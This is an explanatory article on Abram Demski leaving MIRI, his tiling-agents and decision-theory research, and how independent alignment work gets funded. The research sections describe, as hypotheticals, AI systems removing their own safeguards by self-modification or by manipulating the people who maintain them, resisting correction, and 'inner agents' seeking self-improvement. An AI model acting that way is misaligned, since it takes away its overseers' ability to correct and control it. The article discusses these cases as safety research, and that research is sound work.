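# Abram Demski's "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" and independent agent-foundations research

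## Why did Demski leave MIRI, and what did his post say?

The researcher Abram Demski published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a short post, on the discussion site LessWrong on 8 August 2024. He wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had eliminated the team he worked on, that he had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding yet, and that readers could pay for his research directly.

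MIRI is a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. For most of its history it worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and remain safe as they become more capable. Demski works on agent foundations, a branch of alignment research that uses mathematics and philosophy to work out what agents, beliefs, goals and trust are, as groundwork for people who later have to build safe systems. "Embedded Agency", which he wrote with his MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant, examines what happens to the theory of agents when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, as any real computer is. A common model instead places the agent outside its environment, with fixed channels for observing and acting.

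Researchers in this area call much of their work "deconfusion", which means making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about before anyone attempts a solution. They have in mind precedents like Claude Shannon's work, which turned information from a vague idea into a quantity that engineers could calculate. Nobody can predict how long such a step will take, and the argument over Demski's team was largely about time.

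### MIRI's change of course

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in alignment.

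In 2013 MIRI cut back on outreach and took up mathematics. MIRI (2013) explained why in a strategy post that April. It doubted that more outreach would add much, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing outreach with a prestige MIRI could not match. A clearly stated mathematical problem could interest a mathematician who cared nothing about AI risk. Within hours of posting one draft result, MIRI received a comment on it from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers. Mathematics was also cheap to try, since a small workshop cost about $5,000. MIRI hoped that the field's philosophical problems, some of which nobody yet knew how to state, would eventually become mathematical ones. According to the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, its researchers believed that doing theory early would make aligned systems easier to design later.

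From 2017 MIRI put its main effort into a different programme, more engineering-heavy and mostly unpublished, which looked for ways to build AI without relying on ordinary machine learning. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to give it their main efforts. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Slow progress was also a factor, because he thought the field had limited time and that if work went slowly enough it was better to give up and try something else.

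Soares's verdict was about the 2017 programme, not agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI listed new work by its theorists with evident approval, including a large expansion of "Embedded Agency" and four pieces Demski had picked from his own work that year, among them what he called "a large-ish decision theory result". MIRI was then considering becoming a home for many different approaches to alignment, among other options. Over the next two years, it kept the agent-foundations team the same size and, according to a later MIRI footnote, made no effort to expand it.

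In 2013 MIRI had shifted from outreach to mathematics. It announced a shift back towards outreach in January 2024, in a strategy update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. His three objectives were an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of that, and research, with the first two probably taking priority. Bourgon thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AI reached general human-level ability. Meanwhile, policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI had therefore become less hopeful about a technical solution and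 more hopeful about a political one, though its hope for the latter had started very low.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in the update's footnotes. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium and long term. She suggested using MIRI's agent-foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks that regulators could use.

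Neither the January update nor MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave notice that the team would close. In April MIRI still described itself as supporting various technical research programmes. On 14 June it announced in a monthly newsletter that the agent-foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would part ways with MIRI at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI capabilities advanced, the two had grown more pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results in time, and had moved on to other priorities.

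The leadership had considered giving the team a new research focus, or turning it into an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that receives and administers donations for a project that is not itself a charity. The group would have relied on restricted funds, which donors give for one purpose only, as the research project AI Impacts did. MIRI decided that parting ways "made the most sense" and did not explain in the newsletter why it rejected the other two options. It praised the team's "stellar work" and thanked its members for their years of service.

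### Was money the reason?

MIRI was not short of money when it dropped the research team while hiring for communications. In its end-of-year post for 2024, it projected spending of $5.6 million for the year and year-end reserves of $16 million. It expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025 and estimated that its reserves would last just over two years, which is the minimum it tries to keep. It had planned a formal fundraiser, its first since 2019, but decided it did not need one.

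These figures date from six months after the team left, so they already include the savings. MIRI did not give the team's cost separately. If it was $1 million a year, keeping the team for the second half of 2024 would have reduced the reserves to $15.5 million and raised the 2025 budget to between $7.5 million and $8 million. The reserves would still have covered about two years. The leadership could not have known all of this in June, since stock market gains that year accounted for part of the reserves, and earlier in 2024 it had expected them to fall below two years of spending. It also did not know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research in 2019 would pay for policy work. Given this uncertainty, a cautious treasurer might have wanted to make some cuts.

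But caution about money does not explain why MIRI turned down fiscal sponsorship. The researchers would have had to attract their own donations, and MIRI's part would have been mostly administrative. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, said the organisation budgets by asking whether something is worth doing and, if so, how to find the resources. If that is right, MIRI closed the team because its leaders had stopped believing the work was worth MIRI's support, which is also the reason MIRI gave publicly.

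### Should MIRI have kept the team?

Readers immediately discussed this in the comments on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's June newsletter. One was surprised, and argued that the benefit of a pause in AI development is that somebody uses the extra time. The reader asked why MIRI, if it now wanted a pause, would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for research on problems it thought humanity had to solve. The same reader also asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would support themselves.

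Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI but wrote in a personal capacity, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. He said its leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though he considered the field's existence net-positive. He added a two-by-two grid of projects MIRI was open to taking on. One axis separated alignment work from other work, and the other separated projects worth doing without a pause from those worth doing if a pause happened.

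The grid makes it harder to explain the decision by time alone. It includes a category for alignment work that would be useful only after a halt, and slow theoretical research seems to fit there. In another discussion that summer, Bensinger wrote that a well-designed pause might give humanity "quite a few decades", and that he supported work on human enhancement and, "plausibly", on alignment in parallel with efforts to get a pause. If the pause lasts decades, the complaint that agent foundations is too slow is much weaker. The remaining explanations are a belief that this line of research would not succeed even with more time, or that the wrong people are attempting it.

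Soares and Yudkowsky did hold something like the second belief. According to a footnote in the January update, both thought humanity should first enhance its own intelligence, for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Someone who believes that has little reason to fund today's theorists. The objector under the newsletter had anticipated this and answered that one would still want to give those smarter successors as much relevant prior work as possible. That seems right, but how much it matters depends on how useful the successors would find the present work, which nobody in the exchange could estimate.

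Another reader in the thread proposed maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers find useful ideas about alignment, so a year's delay in which nobody finds anything is worth nothing. The two sides disagree about the rate from agent foundations. MIRI's leaders evidently thought it was close to zero, in which case dropping the team loses almost nothing however long the pause lasts. But if the rate is merely low and the pause is long, the loss could be large.

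There was little public evidence about the rate of progress. MIRI's newsletter gave Soares's and Yudkowsky's conclusion without their reasoning, and one commenter asked for a post-mortem on the whole programme. The failure reported in 2020 concerned other research. A reader commenting on the January update had already argued that the record was too thin to support despair. By that reader's count, perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it, and conceptual work often looks unproductive from outside until it succeeds. This is a fair reason to doubt MIRI's confidence, but less of a reason to expect success, because a field close to a breakthrough also looks the same from outside as one that is stuck.

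The MIRI employee who described the budgeting also called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency. That view is compatible with agreeing with the closure, because the leadership doubted what further work would achieve before the deadline.

Some readers welcomed the split for the researchers' sake. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that this kind of research should be ready for a time when AI systems could speed it up, but dropped the letter after talking with the team. An independent group could raise its own money and set its own agenda, which seemed healthier than staying in an organisation "not hopeful about their work". Another reader pointed out that donors who disliked MIRI's politics might now support the theory, and that MIRI could be more controversial without harming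 the researchers. Both arguments favour independence but assume that somebody would fund it, and the team had no funding arranged when MIRI made its announcement.

### The post of 8 August

Demski wrote that he lost his job when MIRI eliminated its agent-foundations team as part of its strategy pivot. He had not resigned, as the post's title might suggest, and he did not present his departure as a protest. He opened the post by calling the matter "slightly old news", as he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

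The closure took up more of Demski's research time than that month. In the first half of 2024, he spent much of his research time engaging with the decision process that ended in the team's elimination, and later applying for grants and looking for jobs. The decision was therefore in the making while MIRI was announcing its new strategy.

Demski had not secured funding. For his own "sanity & happiness" he was mostly taking a break from worrying about it and going back to the research. "In an effort to try the obvious", he had set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters make regular payments to people whose work they like. He did not expect it to become his main income but would be glad if it did, because he would much rather take money from many people who thought his work important than regularly justify that work in grant applications.

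The rest of the post described Demski's plans, under a heading that included the word "probably". Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that it seemed better to continue roughly what he had been doing than to pivot. MIRI had just stopped paying for the work, but the advice from people there fits Bensinger's remark that he was glad the field existed. Demski mainly expected to continue with agent foundations. His chief programme would be "tiling agents", the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. He also planned a broader project of deconfusion, because he saw confusion about concepts such as human values as the bottleneck to progress in AI safety. He remained interested in using modern AI to speed up safety research.

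Demski hoped to work more openly than he had at MIRI by writing more on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, perhaps publishing academic papers, and holding some of his research calls in public. He added that this might depend on his future employer, so in August he had not yet decided to work alone.

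## What research did he want to continue?

In his August post, Demski named "tiling agents" as his main research programme. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat from one moment to the next as a tile repeats across a floor. Demski wants tiling results because an AI system that starts out safe might remove its own safeguards, either by editing its code or by manipulating the people who maintain it.

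*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a more exact definition. (Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport joined the work through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme.) The paper divides an agent into "agent-moments", each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Trust is relative to a stated set of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones and the possible modifications include some that would violate those properties.

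The two agent-moments in this definition of trust can belong to different agents, which is why Demski equates tiling with the question of when one intelligence can justifiably trust another. If a person is judging an AI system, the question becomes whether people would have reason to wish the system were different.

A property can tile without being good. An AI system with terrible goals may choose to keep them, and those goals would then tile. Someone still has to choose which properties are worth preserving, and Demski and his co-authors hope that studying human trust in AI will help them do so.

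### Four reasons to study tiling

In *Seeking Collaborators*, posted in autumn 2024, Demski gave four motivations. One is AI systems trusting their own later versions. He argued that even designers who never plan to let a system modify itself should want safety constraints it would keep, because if it would remove them given the chance, "we are effectively in a fight with it". Another is humans trusting AI systems, which is the alignment problem.

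The third motivation is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. This reverses the roles, because in Demski's terms a corrigible system trusts the humans. When someone approaches to modify it, it does not aim to prevent, encourage or otherwise steer what they do.

The fourth is about rationality in general. A decision theory is a rule for choosing actions. If agents who follow a rule would choose to replace it, the rule is in some sense inconsistent. Demski thinks this test rules out most existing decision theories.

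### An agent that would rewrite itself

Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment "counterfactual mugging" shows how a decision theory can fail the test. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives it $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

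If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this fact sees only a loss of $10 and refuses to pay. But if the same agent had thought about the game before the toss, it would have wanted to rewrite itself into an agent that pays, so its decision theory does not tile. The two most popular theories, causal decision theory (choose the action with the best effects) and evidential decision theory (choose the action that would be the best news), both have this problem.

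Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the problem. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, even when that policy turns out to cost it money, so it hands over the $10. Since it already does what it would have committed to doing, it should have no reason to rewrite itself. Dai proposed the theory in 2009, but Demski and his co-authors knew of no published proof that it tiles.

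### The obstacles

Researchers first studied tiling in formal logic because logicians already had good tools for self-reference. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the main difficulty in a 2013 draft. An agent that takes an action only after proving it safe might consider building a successor that works the same way from the same axioms. Because the agent cannot list everything the successor will do, it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page describes this kind of trust as a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true.

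Löb's theorem rules out the guarantee. It states that if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So the agent can vouch for the successor's proof of a statement only if it can prove that statement itself, and an agent that vouched for all its own proofs could prove anything, including falsehoods. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could then approve only a successor with still weaker axioms.

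Demski told a commenter that he had lost interest in this approach. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that simpler tiling results were possible. Demski also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the overall system than to try to prove every action safe.

A probabilistic agent still needs a way to hold beliefs about itself. The MIRI researchers Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein provided one using "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. No computer we could build appears able to do this. Reflective oracles also make trust too easy, since anyone can trust an agent whose every move they can predict. Demski wants results about Vingean reflection, which means deciding whether to trust an agent whose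 actions one cannot predict in detail. People would face this problem when judging an AI system smarter than themselves.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues described in 2016, does not require this foresight. It models a reasoner with limited computing power as a market in which trading programs bet on mathematical statements, and the market prices serve as the reasoner's probabilities. Classical arguments for probability theory require that no bookmaker could offer the reasoner a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. Logical induction requires only that no efficient trader can exploit the prices without limit, so the prices can be poor at first but improve over time.

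Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result in this setting. His agent eventually expects its own choices to do at least as well as handing control to another efficient program for a fixed number of steps. But the proof works only for programs whose actions the agent can compute in advance. This excludes any program as powerful as the agent, so the result avoids most of the difficulty of Vingean reflection. The set-up also cannot properly represent an environment that predicts the agent, as Omega does.

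Demski could imagine researchers solving this whole area without learning much about whether humans can trust AI, because the results would mainly cover AI systems whose values are completely specified, and human values are not. In "assistance games", a framework associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine learns what a person wants, but the model assumes the person already knows. Demski hoped to describe machines that serve people who are unsure of their own values, and he suspected this would solve the corrigibility problem. He also wanted to cover groups of people with conflicting values, and people and machines that have different concepts. He called his ideas about this last case "murky and speculative".

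### What the two ILIAD papers did

Demski and his co-authors wrote *Understanding Trust* for the 2024 ILIAD conference. The conference's journal, *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), is meant to connect online alignment forums with academia. *Understanding Trust* covers the simplest case, an agent trusting itself, and presents its proofs as preliminary sketches.

In their model, a policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a particular way to a particular observation. Each has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to. So for every self-modifying policy, there is another that behaves the same outwardly without self-modification.

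Their first theorem concerns a version of UDT called UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once:

choose the policy π that maximises E(utility | my policy is π)

Here E is the expected value under the agent's beliefs before any observation. The authors assume the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's success depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. A self-modifying policy then earns exactly as much as its ordinary counterpart, so the agent never strictly prefers it.

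The authors found this theorem unsatisfying, since no later decision is left for the agent to trust. It is also not feasible to build a powerful agent that works out its response to every possible observation in advance. They turned to UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, in which the agent chooses separately for each observation *o*:

choose the action *a* that maximises E(utility | my response to *o* is *a*)

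This agent can be uncertain about its other choices, as Vingean reflection requires, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice. Before the second press, the experimenter erases its memory of the first and tells it that this is the second press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability *q* to its other press being red, pressing red is worth 5*q* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars. Whenever *q* is above two-thirds, it presses red and misses the $10. An agent with this weakness has a reason to change itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

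The second theorem simply assumes such coordination failures away. The authors complained that their agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. Their third theorem has the agent reason about how it makes decisions. Suppose it is considering an action that would force it to do *b* when it later observes *o′*. The proof runs as follows:

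1. Taking the self-modifying action is worth the same as pretending to take it, given that the agent will do *b* at *o′* anyway. This is another fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of an ordinary action now and a response at *o′*.
3. The agent expects at least as much if it knows only that its response at *o′* will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which response that is. The authors call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax" (an argmax is the option that scores highest).
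4. The response from the best pair is also the one the agent would choose at *o′* by considering that observation alone. This assumption rules out failures like the one with the buttons.
5. The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, so the condition about *o′* tells it nothing new and can be dropped. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

The self-modifying action is therefore no better than the best ordinary one. The agent concludes this without knowing what it will later do, which makes the theorem an advance on the other two.

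The assumptions are still strong. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not force further self-modifications. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew the choice. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean requirement. All three theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification. They therefore offer little assurance to anyone relying on a safeguard, because an agent that did not care whether it kept the safeguard would satisfy them.

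A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-like assumption. If the agent's estimate in step 3 is too low by at most ε, then self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the error enters the proof at one step and later steps do not magnify it. The follow-up also argues that a learning agent can shrink the average error towards zero, provided we either make further assumptions about how the agent's choices fit together or require the agent to explore. Exploration is awkward here because, as Demski and his co-authors noted, an agent never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it cannot learn how good the change is.

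*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always succeed and have known effects. Demski dropped this separation in *Communication & Trust*, his paper for ILIAD 2025, where the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the situation of a physical machine, since a robot that walks through a flooded room may damage the hardware it thinks with, even though walking is not normally a form of self-modification. Demski considers the second paper an incremental improvement.

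### The problem of early beliefs

The 2024 paper also describes a problem with combining UDT and logical induction. An updateless agent relies on its initial beliefs, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation. Demski and his co-authors want an agent that acts as if it had updated on the results of its later computation whenever that is advantageous.

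They illustrate the idea with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If, on tails, Omega asks only what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if it thinks the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay regardless. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right. It is harder to say what would count as an observation for an agent that changes its mind by thinking, and they had only conjectures about how to extend the theory.

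### His direction in 2026

While preparing his next tiling theorem, Demski kept thinking of friends who were not convinced by UDT. He addressed them in his February 2026 essay *Coherent Care*. Some philosophers think updateless and ordinary theories answer different questions. On their view, paying Omega is the better policy, but refusing is still the right act once the coin has landed heads.

Demski replies that a decision problem should be defined as a process that takes in a whole decision procedure, consults it wherever a choice comes up, and produces an outcome, rather than as a single moment of choice. This lets one check whether an agent could ever face the problem as described. In one standard example, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking is harmless. Followers of causal decision theory who like smoking will smoke whether or not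 they have the gene, so the statistics cannot be true of them. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a theory by how an agent performs when it has been given false beliefs about its situation. He therefore asks for problems to be "calibrated", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities.

UDT does best on average if calibration applies to the probabilities given what the agent observes. Demski prefers this definition of calibration because he thinks it covers more cases, but he also gives one that favours agents who update, and says he could be persuaded that the two are equally general. The argument for UDT is therefore unlikely to convince someone who prefers the second definition. Demski also suggests that an agent could reasonably refuse Omega if it cares only about the real world and treats the result of the toss as part of what it cares about. He has not fully worked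 out this idea, but it weakens counterfactual mugging as evidence against agents that update.

But UDT needs a prior, the set of beliefs from which the agent judges policies, and the decision problem does not supply one. Demski thinks having to assume one is a serious drawback when a human and an AI system understand the world through different concepts. Trust between humans and AI systems that differ in this way is the kind that matters most for safety.

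In an undated description of his work for applicants to MATS, a research mentoring programme, Demski says he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. His new model has two logical inductors that both learn over time. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI progress, and Demski wants to know when one should trust the other. His focus has therefore moved from self-trust to trust between humans and AI. Logical induction mainly guarantees good behaviour in the long run and permits a finite number of mistakes, so a proof that the AI inductor eventually deserves trust might not help people who have to decide this year.

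### Is there an easier way?

A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested that Demski had chosen an unnecessarily hard problem. Researchers could instead assume that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI system it produces becomes very powerful, as in today's deep learning. The reader thought it might be easier to show that such a system would end up with desirable properties than to build a theory of AI that can rewrite itself completely.

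Demski asked how anyone could be confident that such a system would not improve itself. He argued that if people do not understand the algorithm that training produced, they cannot rule out "inner agents" with their own views on self-improvement. He added that studying what the training converges to would not be enough, because convergence takes too long in any interesting system. The reader answered that good enough guarantees would already show any misaligned parts were contained, but doubted that people could work out how to set up such training within two decades.

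Demski is right that choosing a learning algorithm does not determine what it learns. But his point about convergence also applies to logical induction, so it gives little reason to prefer his approach.

Demski wrote in 2024 that significant improvements were possible with focused attention, but that tiling results had "a long way to go" before they could offer concrete advice, or at least advice that was not obvious. He thought this was part of the reason so few people worked on them. Of the people who had worked on tiling, he knew of no one else who still did. In another undated MATS description, he mentions guessing what advice the finished theory would give and using the guesses to suggest machine-learning research on systems like today's. This work is more speculative but might be useful sooner.

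## Who paid for the work after he left?

Most replies to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* advised Demski on how to ask for money. The top tier on his Patreon page was then $50 a month, and one reader told him he would need hundreds of supporters at that price to make a salary. Readers wanted him to add much higher tiers, including one at $10,000 a month, because people can't choose a tier that isn't offered.

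The arithmetic supports them. To raise $10,000 a month before fees, Demski would need 2,000 supporters at $5, 200 at $50 or 20 at $500. Few people follow this kind of research closely, so finding 20 supporters is far more plausible than finding 200. Demski replied that supporters could already type in a larger sum, but he accepted the point, and somebody soon signed up for a $500 tier. One reader had chosen the $50 tier partly because it was the highest, and guessed that the $500 supporter had done the same. This reader's rule was to add a new top tier whenever someone buys the current one.

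Readers also made smaller suggestions. Visitors to the page saw tiers of $5, $10 and $20 and had to click an arrow to see the rest, so one reader proposed showing $50, $200 and $500 first. Another recommended fun names for the tiers, and the ideas included "Logical inductor" and "Bayesian tyrant". Someone who had skimmed the post and missed the Patreon link asked Demski to repeat it at the end, which he did. One commenter thought that Ko-fi, a rival service, charged lower fees.

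The suggestion that mattered most was to apply on Manifund as well, a US charity whose website lets people post projects and donors fund them publicly. Because Manifund is a charity, US taxpayers can deduct what they give through it.

High tiers only partly fit Demski's hope of relying on many direct supporters instead of grant applications. Twenty supporters at $500 would spare him the applications, but losing one of them would cost him as much as losing ten supporters at $50.

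### From Patreon to a private donor

When Demski drafted a Manifund page, which he meant to post in December 2024, Patreon was bringing in about $2,000 a month, enough to cover about a sixth of his $144,000 budget for 2025. He estimated that he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and budgeted 60% of that, or $124,800 for a year of full-time work, plus $19,200 for health insurance.

He had also applied to two institutional funders in mid-2024. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations chiefly for the donor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF gave him $10,000 early in its process and then declined the application. The other was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future. It had not given him a definite answer when he wrote the draft.

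That autumn Demski recruited people through AI Safety Camp to work with him on tiling. He wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that nobody was funding him for this and that he was still looking for money, though he had some options in mind. A reader again asked whether Demski could apply on Manifund.

He never posted the December draft, because he found a private donor by other means. Taxes and similar complications made the money hard to transfer, and the two spent about six months and paid some lawyers' fees working out how to do it. They settled on Manifund, a site readers had been recommending since August 2024. Manifund staff check that a project is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission, then send the money to the recipient's account on the site, where the recipient can withdraw it.

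Demski finally posted the page in 2025, mainly so that this donor could pay him. He set the goal at $100,000 because he expected the donor to give that much. At his budgeted rate, the money would last a little over eight months, though he thought he could live on it for a year with some compromises. Raising the same amount through Patreon would have taken more than four years.

On the page, he still gave the kind of justification he had hoped to avoid writing, listing 19 academic-style papers (12 of them peer-reviewed), 294 citations and 217 LessWrong posts. He also gave donors reasons for doubt. He wrote that abstract research of this type often takes decades to reach an application, while many people expect superintelligence within a few years, and that AI might soon speed up the research, but perhaps too late.

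He also did not promise to work only on tiling. He gave a 75% probability that he would spend at least 60% of his time on it over the next year, and the same probability that he would spend at least 30% on nearer-term work with language models. If he took another job during the funded period, he would return a proportional share of the money. A committee comparing a hundred applications might mark him down for such loose terms, but a donor who already trusts him has less reason to object to them.

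Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recommends that more donors fund researchers this way, by giving unconditional grants to individuals whose judgement they trust. He argues that people who must keep making their work understandable to funders get less done and avoid ambitious projects. Mowshowitz is a blogger who has evaluated applications for SFF. Anonymous donors pay for his own writing, so he knows the arrangement well but also has a reason to like it. The main drawback is that only the donor checks whether the work is worth the money, and a donor can stop paying without telling anyone else why.

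In January 2026 Demski reported that he had obtained funding during 2025 for both 2025 and 2026. The money came from grants and donations that paid for his continued research at specific prices, and his total runway extended beyond 2026. He did not name the funders or give the amounts. He was opening the Manifund page to anyone who wanted to fund his work in 2027.

### How SFF picks its grants

*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes how SFF's funding round in the second half of 2024 worked. The round took place after Demski had applied, and Mowshowitz was one of its twelve "recommenders", or evaluators.

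An application goes first to "speculation granters", who can send money immediately. Any application that receives at least $10,000 from them enters the main round, so Demski's $10,000 was the minimum. Each recommender then estimates how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation. For instance, a recommender might decide that an applicant's first $100,000 would be very valuable and anything beyond that nearly worthless. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much money each recommender controls.

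Software then allocates the money in turns until it runs out. On each turn, a recommender's next $1,000 goes to the applicant that recommender thinks would use it best, given what everyone has allocated so far. SFF deducts any speculation grant from the final amount, so an applicant gets more only if the recommenders allocate more than the speculation granters already gave.

Under these rules, one enthusiastic recommender helps an applicant more than general approval does. A project can still get money if one recommender ranks it first and the other eleven consider it worthless, while one that all twelve rank thirtieth may get nothing. SFF reduces this effect with a simulated recommender, which allocates some of the money according to the average of everyone's estimates.

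SFF's refusal therefore probably means that no recommender wanted to give Demski much more than the $10,000 he already had. It does not mean that they thought the research was bad. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to evaluate and compared the job to blitz chess. He read most applications once and was most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, which he admitted favours insiders. Demski had worked in the field for over a decade, so this bias should have helped him.

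The subject may have hurt his chances. Mowshowitz still saw a lot of value in agent foundations but gave it less emphasis than he had as a recommender in 2021, because he thought less time was left before very powerful AI. He also said that evaluators find it hard to back abstract mathematics on the chance that it will change the world. Only six of the twelve recommenders agreed to be named in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the others may have had different reasons.

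Under its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend money for independent researchers in Demski's position only if they have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply.

### SFF's 2025 grants for agent foundations

SFF had expected to distribute $10–20 million in its next round. It recommended $34.33 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About $29 million of that was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

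The round had a Main Track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with three each. Every recommender could evaluate any eligible application, but the Freedom recommenders gave extra weight to preventing concentrations of power and the Fairness recommenders to helping disempowered people. These are the grants closest to Demski's field, with MIRI's for comparison. The Fairness Track contributed to none of them.

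| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Averaged recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE, technical research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
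| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) was set up after the MIRI team closed. Someone involved with it commented on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter that AFFINE had applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received "relatively small amounts". The commenter expected that individuals would probably keep applying separately. SFF described AFFINE's two grants only as general support and did not list the researchers they would pay, so the grants don't show what Demski earned.

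AFFINE's algorithm-design grant shows how much an enthusiastic recommender matters. The Main Track gave it nothing, and the Freedom Track supplied four-fifths of the money. The Eisenstat Research Program did far better because it had support in both tracks and a high average. Its work is done by Sam Eisenstat, who proved the tiling result for logical inductors. Demski hopes that a lemma of Payor's can replace Löb's theorem in explaining how AI systems might cooperate. SFF had already awarded Payor a speculation grant of $210,000, and the award stayed at that amount because the recommenders arrived at a lower one, $202,000.

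Excluding MIRI, the five grants total $1,179,000, or 3.4% of the round. Other theorists also received money, including $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, so the field's share was somewhat higher. MIRI received more than the five grants combined, a year after closing its agent-foundations team.

Most of MIRI's money, $1,392,000, was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add a dollar for each dollar MIRI raised from others by the end of 2025. The other $215,000 was a speculation grant that SFF had awarded it. Organisations that accepted pledges got a boost in the calculation, because the software counted the outside money they would have to raise. The five theory grants were smaller but had no matching condition.

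### Did MIRI's leaders fund MIRI?

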